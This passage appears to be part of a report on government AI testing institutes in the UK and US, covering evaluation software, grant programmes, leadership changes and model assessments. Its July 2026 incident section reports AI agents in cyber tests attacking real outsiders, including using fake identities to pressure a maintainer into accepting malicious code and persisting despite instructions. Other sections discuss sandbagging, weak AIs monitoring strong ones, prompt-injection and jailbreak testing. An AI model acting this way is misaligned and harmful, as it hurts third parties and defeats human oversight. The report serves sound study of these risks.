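A shared tool like Inspect makes skills easier to transfer between a government institute, a university and a company. A researcher who has written solvers and scorers at the institute can do the same work anywhere that uses Inspect, and can rerun another group's test without learning its private software. Students can learn Inspect for free before they apply for a job, though it is unclear how often knowing it gets anyone hired.

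In June 2026 the institute released an Engineering Playbook containing parts of the software behind its evaluations. In July it demonstrated the playbook in Seoul to the international network of government institutes, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Using the same software doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, however. The species researchers kept Inspect's default limits on answer length, which varied by provider. Grok 3 could write up to 131,072 tokens, while the models running on the researchers' own machines could write only 4,096. The difference probably mattered little for short answers about animals, but in a long cyber test a low limit could make a capable model look incompetent. A tester needs enough experience to think of checking these limits.

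### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed data leaving a research system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An AI agent in a cyber test had attacked a real software project.

The institute had been comparing an existing range with a new one, and had run seven models a total of 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that agents took against real people or organisations in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

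In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access so that it could download tools as a human attacker would. This was therefore not an escape. By then the institute had a good deal of expertise in containment. In August 2025 it had published a toolkit for isolating agents, and in March 2026 a benchmark of their ability to break out. This work mostly aimed to protect the tester's own systems, which no agent attacked in July. The institute had paid too little attention to what an agent could do to outside parties.

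The institute had also made mistakes at earlier steps of the test. In some runs, the agent's badly configured prompt made the task appear unsolvable within the rules. The testers hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because they hadn't thought models with alignment training needed that instruction. Nobody was watching the runs live. The attacks began on 25 July, three days before general security monitoring picked up the unusual traffic. The institute then stopped all the runs within an hour.

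The runs in this incident affected each other. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The Wilson formula assumes that runs are independent, so a confidence interval calculated from nine runs in 43 would be misleading.

In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) looked at how far the model's own alignment was to blame. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the details in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the progress summary Mythos 5 was working from just before the attack, edited it, and let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. The edits added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With 16 edits, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample, even though it would say the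 attack would harm a real person when asked separately. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Explicit instructions therefore helped a lot, but they still failed 12% of the time, so they can't replace blocking the connection. They might work better in the original prompt than in a summary. Newer models may not solve the problem either. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in these replays, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected it was being tested.

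The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations, and was resuming most of the work. These changes require network engineers who can let an agent download a tool without letting it contact strangers, and people who can build a monitor, often using another language model, that recognises an attack as it happens. A testing team also needs someone who can handle an incident. In July this meant shutting down the runs, tracing what the agents had done, working with the code-sharing platform GitHub to remove what they had left behind, and contacting the people they had targeted.

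Most of this is conventional computer security, and other governments have started to take an interest in it. The Australian government's cyber security website now has guidance called *Securing AI testing environments*. The replay experiments needed researchers who could build a simulation realistic enough that a frontier model wouldn't detect it. The institute couldn't do this for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Järviniemi and colleagues left out of their replay results because it detected the simulation too often.

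## UK public money for outside research, including theory

The UK institute has worked with outside researchers since 2023, when it was still a taskforce. At first it wanted tests and demonstrations. By 2025 it was also paying economists and mathematicians to do theory, so its grants are the best available evidence that state money funds more than experiments on language models.

### Partners for the 2023 summit

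When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, his department employed one frontier AI researcher and the Bletchley summit was less than five months away. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) therefore turned to outside organisations and named the first six in September. It had 11 such organisations by the end of October, according to Hogarth's second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*.

| Partner | Task |
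|---|---|
| ARC Evals (now METR) | Assess risks from models slightly beyond the current frontier |
| Redwood Research; RAND | Help with the same work |
| Trail of Bits | Study how frontier AI affects cybersecurity |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Lend its two founders to develop tests of social effects |
| Center for AI Safety | Connect the taskforce with other scientists |
| Apollo Research | Study how people might lose control of AI systems |
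| OpenMined | Build infrastructure for safety research across governments and research groups |
| Advai; Faculty; Gryphon Scientific | Not stated |

Most of the stated tasks were experiments or help with running them. The Alignment Research Center also had theorists, and its co-founder Paul Christiano sat on the taskforce's advisory board, but the taskforce partnered only with the center's testing team. Hogarth published no prices in either progress report, and some partners may have worked for free.

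The summit partly explains this choice. The Frontier AI Taskforce planned ten-minute demonstrations of misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress, and theoretical results would have been hard to show ministers in that time.

The institute's priorities hadn't changed much a year later. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung described its mission as giving governments an "empirical understanding" of AI safety. The institute had just offered a bounty for new evaluations and agent scaffolds, and was looking for collaborators on safeguards, the science of evaluations, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

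### Systemic safety grants and the Challenge Fund

The institute's first grant scheme, the systemic safety grants announced in May 2024, focused less on models than on what might go wrong as hospitals, banks and transport networks adopt AI. Universities, businesses and nonprofits submitted more than 300 applications. According to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, two public funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, led the assessment. More than 150 reviewers cut the list to 82, an expert panel assessed these, and the institute picked 20. Each project got up to £200,000, for a total of at most £4 million.

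Judging by their titles, about five of the 20 projects test how AI models or agents behave. One at Oxford, for example, evaluates agents that use a computer's operating system. Most of the others study people and institutions, such as how organisations can investigate and learn from AI accidents. At least one is close to philosophy. Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang, also at Oxford, are applying one of Chang's ideas to AI: that two options can be "on a par", meaning neither is better but they aren't exactly equal.

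The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, funds work closer to the institute's own testing. It offers £50,000 to £200,000 for research on problems such as cyberattacks and attempts to bypass safeguards. Applicants must work at an academic institution or a nonprofit, in the UK or abroad. Those who pass the first stage refine their proposals with a member of the institute's staff.

The AI Security Institute normally pays grants monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones, according to its *Grants* page. This makes a grant work rather like a contract, which suits theorists badly. It is also awkward for small nonprofits, which have to cover salaries before the money arrives.

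### The Alignment Project

The institute sought a much wider range of applicants with the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. In the official grant notice, *The Alignment Project*, it welcomed applications from everyone, including researchers who had never thought about alignment. The sum was large for this field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared it with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of such work, had given to technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year.

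By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its announcement *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The average award is therefore about £450,000, more than twice the maximum under either of the earlier schemes. Recipients can also get computing time and advice from the institute's alignment team.

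| Programme | Total | Size of grant | Awards | Who could apply | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic safety grants | At most £4 million | Up to £200,000 | 20 | Universities, businesses and nonprofits | Two UK public funding bodies |
| Challenge Fund | Not stated | £50,000 to £200,000 | Not stated | Academic institutions and nonprofits | – |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | £50,000 to £1 million | 60 | Researchers worldwide, in any discipline | Governments, companies and philanthropic funders |

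Only part of the £27 million is British public money. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and the other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, several philanthropic funders, and public bodies in Canada and Australia. The Canadian research organisation CIFAR committed $1 million to four of the projects (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). But the institute ran the competition, so the choice of projects still shows what a government body was willing to support.

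### Funded projects by method

The call for proposals leaned heavily towards theory. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the AI Security Institute deliberately concentrated on areas it thought the safety community underrated, and listed them from the most theoretical to the most empirical. Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, a notice for grant applicants, lists information theory and cryptography first, then complexity theory (the study of how much computation a problem needs), economic and game theory, probabilistic methods and learning theory. On the institute's website, two of the project's advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, praised its pursuit of "provable guarantees".

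Funded projects are better evidence of what a funder supports than a call for proposals, which shows only what the funder hopes to get. Announcements and papers describe the methods of at least seven of the funded projects.

Three of the seven mainly build language models or experiment on them. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Bengio also advises the Alignment Project, which is a possible conflict of interest, though expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Germany has funding for five full-time researchers for two years to study whether models can detect that they are being tested. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports experiments on a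 stage between a model's initial training and its final tuning. It credits both the Alignment Project and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

Another three projects are mainly theoretical. In one, economists at Yale and MIT are applying the economics of incentives to AI. The other two are at Stanford, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Benjamin Van Roy is working on a mathematical model of how training produces a dangerously misaligned system, and John Duchi leads a project on what data AI agents need in order to reflect people's honest preferences. Duchi is a statistician, so his project is probably theoretical, although he could study the question by experiment.

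Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, also at Stanford, combine theory and experiment. Today's training methods can produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Silverstein helped develop a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. She and Ganguli will test it at scale, including on the type of network used in language models.

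| Main method | Projects | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on language models | LawZero; ELLIS Institute; *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* | 3 |
| Theory | Incentives (Yale and MIT); model of misalignment (Stanford); preference data (Stanford) | 3 |
| Theory and experiment | Predictable training (Stanford) | 1 |
| Human studies | – | 0 |

One of the three theoretical projects is in game theory, and the two at Stanford are closest to learning theory. None is in complexity theory, although it was near the top of the list of priorities. The sample contains no human studies, possibly by chance, since the institute lists cognitive science among the fields the 60 projects cover. Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang at the Canadian institute Amii received two more grants, but Amii's (2026) announcement describes their aim as more trustworthy and secure AI, which could involve almost any method.

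Seven projects are far too few to estimate theory's share of the money, especially as the institute picked three of them to illustrate its range. But at least two of the seven are pure theory, so state money doesn't go only to experiments.

### Two theoretical projects

The Yale and MIT project uses mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules, such as those of an auction, that give people with private information a reason to be honest. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies it to an AI system whose preferences and capabilities are unknown, and includes no experiments on models.

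One of their results concerns sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly in a test. Because an AI can hide abilities it has but can't fake ones it lacks, the value of a test depends on whether capable or weak AIs need restricting.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to order supplies. The right amount to spend varies from day to day, with every figure from £0 to £100 equally likely, and only the AI knows it. A well-aligned AI spends the right amount, while a misaligned one tries to spend £20 too much. The company's loss is the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The company can test how capable the AI is and then set a spending limit. If it knew the AI was misaligned, the best limit would be £80, because a lower limit would block too many necessary purchases and a higher one would allow too much waste.

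If weak AIs are the misaligned ones, the test lets the company do as well as if it had known everything from the start. The company lets an AI that passes spend up to £100 and limits one that fails to £80. This works because a weak AI can't pass and a capable one gains nothing by failing.

If capable AIs are the misaligned ones, the company would like to reverse the limits and give the higher one to AIs that fail the test, but then a capable AI will fail on purpose. The company therefore has to set the same limit for both kinds, which makes the test useless. If the two kinds are equally likely, the best single limit is about £86.

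Bergemann and colleagues prove this for a more general model, in which an AI's capability determines which actions it can take. The result matters for the institute's own work because AI companies already use evaluations to decide how widely to deploy a model. The proof assumes that an AI can always hide its abilities, which would be false if elicitation succeeded.

Bergemann and colleagues also study a weak AI that monitors a stronger one, with a more encouraging result. The weak AI can see how the strong one is biased, perhaps by reading its reasoning, and picks the strong AI's rewards from a menu that people have written. With the right menu, the strong AI does exactly what people want, even if nobody knows the weak AI's own bias. A real monitor might not see the strong AI's bias that clearly. They call their setting "oversimplified" and hope it will lead to more serious empirical work.

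Van Roy's project, *A Mathematical Model of Misalignment*, aims to explain how training produces an AI with the wrong goals, a possibility that Bergemann and colleagues take as given. Such a theory has to define the training process and the harmful outcome precisely enough to prove when one leads to the other. If it worked, a developer could check for the dangerous conditions before training a system, when there is nothing yet to test. Its assumptions will probably be the weak point, because a proof about a simplified training process may not hold for a real one.

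### Theory inside the institute

Some of the institute's own staff also worked on theory, particularly on debate. In this method, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge who couldn't answer it alone.

If two AIs disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps, a judge can ask each for the value halfway through. If they agree, their dispute is about the second half, and if they don't, it starts in the first. Each question halves the part in dispute, so after about 20 questions only one step is left, and the judge can check it by hand. Complexity theorists want to know how far this reduction in checking extends to other problems, and when a dishonest AI could still win.

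Irving proposed debate in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, well before he joined the government, and kept working on it there. He co-wrote *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), which is about how much checking the judge has to do. Australia's government also supports this kind of research. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) came out of a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute, with money from the Australian department that also backs the Alignment Project.

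The British government's interest in theory seems to have depended a lot on Irving. The 2023 partnerships included almost no theory. Irving joined in 2024, and the fund with theory at the top of its list opened in 2025.

### Resolution

In 2026 Irving launched a nonprofit to work on aligning superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. His co-founders were Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, from the institute's alignment team, and four people from Timaeus, a nonprofit that uses a mathematical theory of learning to study how neural networks develop. They first called it Sequent. Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that they renamed it Resolution about two weeks after the launch, having found that a friend's start-up was already called Sequent.

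The founders of Resolution argue that AI companies mostly find alignment methods that work on current models without learning when those methods will fail. They want stronger reasons for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligence. They plan to combine proofs about simplified training processes with experiments on real models, and to have AI systems do much of the research. They expect theory to make automation easier, because researchers can use proofs as well as experiments to catch an AI's mistakes. They admit that all their research directions could fail, that AI systems still lack the best researchers' judgement about which questions to ask, and that automation may not work in time.

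Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, granted Resolution $160 million. Of this, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The base grant alone is about three times the size of the whole Alignment Project. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, while the Alignment Project took about seven months from launch to awards, though it had 800 applications to assess.

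The institute supported this work. It employed Irving for more than two years while he published complexity theory, and his colleagues ran a fund that paid economists and mathematicians to work on alignment. The founders also cite the collaboration between the institute's alignment team and Timaeus as a main reason for joining forces. But the institute didn't originate the research, since debate was already years old and Timaeus had built its own programme outside government.

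Resolution's plans were probably too big for the institute. It wants 40 to 80 staff within two years and a great deal of computing power, whereas the institute has about 100 technical staff for all its work. It also offers pay well above the norm for nonprofits and universities, and the institute, which pays at most £145,000, might struggle to match it. The founders say they didn't join an AI company because they think safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, and because they "might need to yell" if alignment turns out to be too hard. They don't explain why they left the government, so scale is only the most likely reason, though they would also have found it hard to speak out as civil servants.

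The Alignment Project has stalled. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute promised a new round of applications for that summer. It now says on its project page, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. It gives no reason there, but the loss of senior members of the team that ran the fund probably contributed. The institute did support theory, but that support seems to have depended more on a few people than on a lasting official commitment.

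Resolution will not fully replace the fund for outside theorists. It has only a small budget for grants to others, and it doesn't plan to recruit early-career people who need a lot of mentoring. It is also hiring experimenters and engineers, because its founders want to test their theories with experiments. A young mathematician who could have applied to the Alignment Project in 2025 may have fewer places to apply now.

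## The US centre: a small budget and changing orders

The US AI Safety Institute began in November 2023, the same week as Britain's. The Biden administration placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement methods and technical standards. NIST can't make an AI developer hand over a model, so the institute depended on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign, in 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

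### Founding, job cuts and a new name

The institute's best-known early technical hire was Paul Christiano, co-founder of the Alignment Research Center, who became its head of AI safety in April 2024. He had done a lot of theoretical work, but the institute hired him mainly to design and run tests of frontier models.

Jobs at the institute looked much less safe after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February. The same month, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss up to 500 probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires. The institute was little more than a year old, so the cuts could have included much of its staff. NIST ended up dismissing far fewer people.

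In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The tone changed, but Lutnick still wanted the centre to evaluate commercial models and protect national security. The main change was more attention to foreign models and less to safety in general.

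A month later the White House published its AI Action Plan, which gave the centre 17 tasks, including security research, tests relevant to national security, comparisons of American and foreign AI, and voluntary standards. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that the plan recommends these actions but doesn't legally require them. The plan also came without enough money to carry them out.

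### Changing orders in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre, then replaced him within days. Mitchell reports that the department changed its mind during his onboarding, while the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote in a letter that Burns was removed four days into the job (Khanna, 2026). The department said only that it wanted to go in a different direction. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, and Khanna wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility to the company. That explanation is plausible but unproven. The administration was still willing to work with Anthropic on testing, since the centre had renegotiated its agreement with the company by early May. The centre had also signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

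Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced Burns. Fall resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

On 2 June, during Fall's short time in charge, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which moved part of the government's testing elsewhere. Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency must develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. They also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The government can then ask the developer for up to 30 days' access before the model goes to a first group of "trusted partners", but the developer may refuse.

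The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models instead. These centres have cleared staff and don't depend on money from AI developers. That would create testing jobs outside both the NSA and the US centre, though mostly for people with security clearance.

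The White House was slow to explain how the order would work. In early August, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked it to explain how it assesses models, as MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026) reported. Officials finalised a voluntary testing framework that month but hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

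### The reported halt to publication

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to stop publishing its model reviews while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report. The centre could still test models internally and work with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

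Some in Trump's own party also objected to the order. The Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let the centre publish where possible (Budd, 2026). He argued that its findings help outside researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

The centre then published an assessment of a Chinese model that hadn't even existed when the halt was reported.

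| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 May | The centre publishes an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | The Wall Street Journal reports the halt |
| 16 June | The Chinese company Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 |
| 26 June | Budd asks the White House to allow publication |
| 8 July | The centre completes its assessment of GLM-5.2 |
| 17 July | The centre publishes the assessment |

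NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so someone was still editing it on the day it came out.

The halt was therefore not complete, at least in July. Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models, which the centre can test without a confidential agreement with the developer. They may instead have lifted the ban briefly or never applied it strictly. The first explanation best fits Khanna's complaint in August. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), he objected that the centre had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on either, although the centre had listed foreign political bias among the things it measures.

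Little seems to have followed. The centre's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still features GLM-5.2 as its news item. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research.

### Another name and a move towards the White House

The centre's new name, CAISSI, dates from autumn 2026. In September, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The term normally means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but the centre uses "SI" for the same commercial models it previously called AI, so the change of name is not evidence of a new research programme.

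The change in who supervises the staff probably matters more. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would work under Kratsios and Cairncross. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

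Two former government officials told the Associated Press that by November officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could change or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right, since a team may get more money because it has become more useful to the people who control what it can publish.

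### How the centre tested GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. The centre ran it on its own cloud servers, so it didn't need Z.ai's permission. The centre also reproduced two of the company's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) measures capabilities with nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. The table shows seven of them and leaves out two mathematics contests with results similar to those of the one listed. Scores are percentages, but the benchmarks measure success differently.

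| Benchmark and task | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: build attacks on the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: capture-the-flag challenges | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
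| SWE-Bench Verified: fix reported software faults | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience: science olympiad problems | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025: school competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The centre concluded that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release. The hedge is justified because GLM-5.2 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by only a point or two on most of these tests and did slightly worse on PortBench, with all of these differences within the margin of error. Its clearest lead was on the capture-the-flag challenges, where DeepSeek's score is partly an estimate.

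The gap to the American models is much clearer, especially in software and cyberattacks. The mathematics tests barely distinguish the models because every model gets nearly everything right. PortBench is more informative, partly because the centre wrote it and keeps it private, so developers can't train on the answers. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but the centre found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

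To compare models over time, the centre borrowed item response theory from the people who design school exams. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model succeeds is:

pᵢⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The centre reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. A model 400 points above another would solve about 91% of the tasks on which the weaker one has an even chance, because odds of 1 to 1 become 10 to 1. The centre fitted the overall scale to 35 models and 15 benchmarks. The method can place two models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as enough other results connect them.

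On this scale, GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. On a separate cyber scale, it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. These lags are useful to officials who want to know how far Chinese companies are behind, but a single number per model doesn't show how much the gap varies by task. GLM-5.2 was nearly level with the best American models in school mathematics but scored about half as high as Mythos Preview on PortBench.

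The centre also tested whether attackers could hijack GLM-5.2 as it worked as an agent by hiding instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents it read. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked. The centre then used an automated system to search for new attacks, and GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these for longer than other open-weight models, but not for as long as the American models.

Results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when testers added published tricks for getting round refusals. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack step by step without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. The biology test measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were right,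 so it can't show how much someone planning a poisoning would learn.

The safeguard results are less important for an open-weight model, since a user who runs it can remove its refusal behaviour. Testers tried only prompts, so they measured how easily someone could misuse the model without removing that behaviour.

The capability scores may also be too low. The centre limited PortBench and the capture-the-flag challenges to a million tokens per task, counting each input token as less than one, and the UK institute has found that tests with small token budgets understate what recent models can do. The centre also switched off some safeguards on the American models to see their full abilities, so an ordinary customer wouldn't get the same performance from them on hacking tasks.

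The whole assessment took 22 days from the model's release. The centre ran its agents with Inspect, the UK institute's software.

### Money

Congress gave the centre $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026. IFP puts the centre's operating budget at about $15 million because it also received a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Proposals for later years differ by a factor of five.

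| Source of figure | Amount per year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Congress, 2024 to 2026 | $10 million | Received |
| IFP's operating budget for 2026 | $15 million | Includes half of the loan |
| House bill to give the centre a basis in law | $20 million | Approved by committee |
| IFP's "limited" centre | $26 million | Estimate |
| President's budget request for 2027 | $27 million | Proposed |
| IFP's "equipped" centre | $84 million | Estimate |
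| Representative Jay Obernolte | Close to $100 million | He withdrew the amendment |

IFP's "limited" centre could run basic tests and set basic standards, while the $84 million version could do everything in the AI Action Plan. The centre gets about an eighth of what its British counterpart does, according to the Associated Press. This comparison is more useful than IFP's calculation that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget. The $850 million figure is a poor guide to what the centre needs, because testing a model costs the same whatever the size of the government paying for it.

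Obernolte, a Republican who sponsored the House bill, proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the centre would need. Kratsios told him at a hearing in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He explained that the experts it needs can easily earn more in the private sector.

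IFP's model assumes that everyone earns $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, and costs about $350,000 once overheads are added. At that cost, the centre could employ 28 people on $10 million or 42 on $15 million, with nothing left for computing or contracts. Actual salaries may be quite different. The assumed salary is almost the same as the UK institute's maximum, and IFP expects that senior researchers would need to be paid more.

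### Federal posts, guests and partners

The centre's small budget gives it good reason to use people it doesn't employ. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited experts to apply for federal posts, come as guest researchers or collaborate through nonprofits. Guest researchers usually stay on another organisation's payroll. This costs the centre little and is fairly safe for the guests, who have jobs to go back to, but it only works if their employers will release them. IFP also suggests borrowing staff from other agencies, but doubts that such stopgaps could support even a limited centre.

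The centre also works with companies. In February 2025 it agreed to do joint research with Scale AI, one of several companies that build tests for governments. Their first benchmark, DualChem, came out in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose chemistry as the subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks, while Scale had the staff to build a good test.

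DualChem has 600 questions on topics such as designing and making molecules. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Older tests tend to ask for something obviously harmful, but DualChem's questions could come from an honest chemist or a dangerous one, since the same process might make a medicine or a poison. Scale keeps the questions private so that models can't learn them in training.

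Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They got around half of the questions right on average, and the best got about 67%. The models' assessments of how risky a question was often differed from those of human experts. Models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

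These results don't show how much a model would help a beginner make a weapon. A wrong answer might waste her time or send her in a useful direction, and she might have found a right one in a textbook. To measure the help, researchers would have to compare how people do on tasks with and without a model, which is slower and more expensive than marking 600 answers.

### The centre as a career choice

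The centre advertised for software engineers, AI researchers, cyber and biosecurity experts, computational and structural biologists, and people who know how to check whether a measurement is valid. This range of skills is broader than in the UK institute's 2026 adverts for research posts, which concentrated on language-model engineering. A statistician could work on the uncertainty of test scores, for example, or on whether one language model can reliably mark another's answers. The centre's research blog covers similar problems, including how agents cheat in tests.

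The call offers much less to people who study alignment. Its examples are mostly about capabilities, security and measurement. The centre looks for hidden malicious behaviour, but mainly the kind a foreign adversary might have planted in a model. A researcher studying whether American models deceive users without anyone having planted that behaviour would have trouble finding her subject in the list, and a theorist would have even more trouble.

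Job security at the centre depends a lot on the role. The centre had three heads between April and July 2026, counting Burns and the acting one, and its name has changed twice since it was founded. Burns's case also suggests that people in senior posts can be at risk if they have worked for a company in dispute with the government. Technical staff may be less exposed, because Congress kept the budget at $10 million through a change of president and the centre went on signing testing agreements with developers. But the Associated Press reports departures from the centre, without saying how many people left or why.

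Many researchers want to publish their work so that other people can check and build on it, and future employers can see what they can do. A ban on publication matters more at the centre than at an AI company, because the centre can't compensate with high pay. It matters most to people early in their careers or on a short "tour of duty" (a phrase used by both Kratsios and the UK institute), who might leave after two years with no work they can show. People from intelligence work are used to not publishing, and may care more about access to unreleased models and to the officials who act on the results.

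The halt has put the centre's staff at a disadvantage compared with its partners. In October, Scale could announce DualChem and name the researcher who led it, while the centre's own reports had apparently stopped. There is no good evidence yet that the halt has made recruiting harder.

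## Laws and proposals that require outside testing

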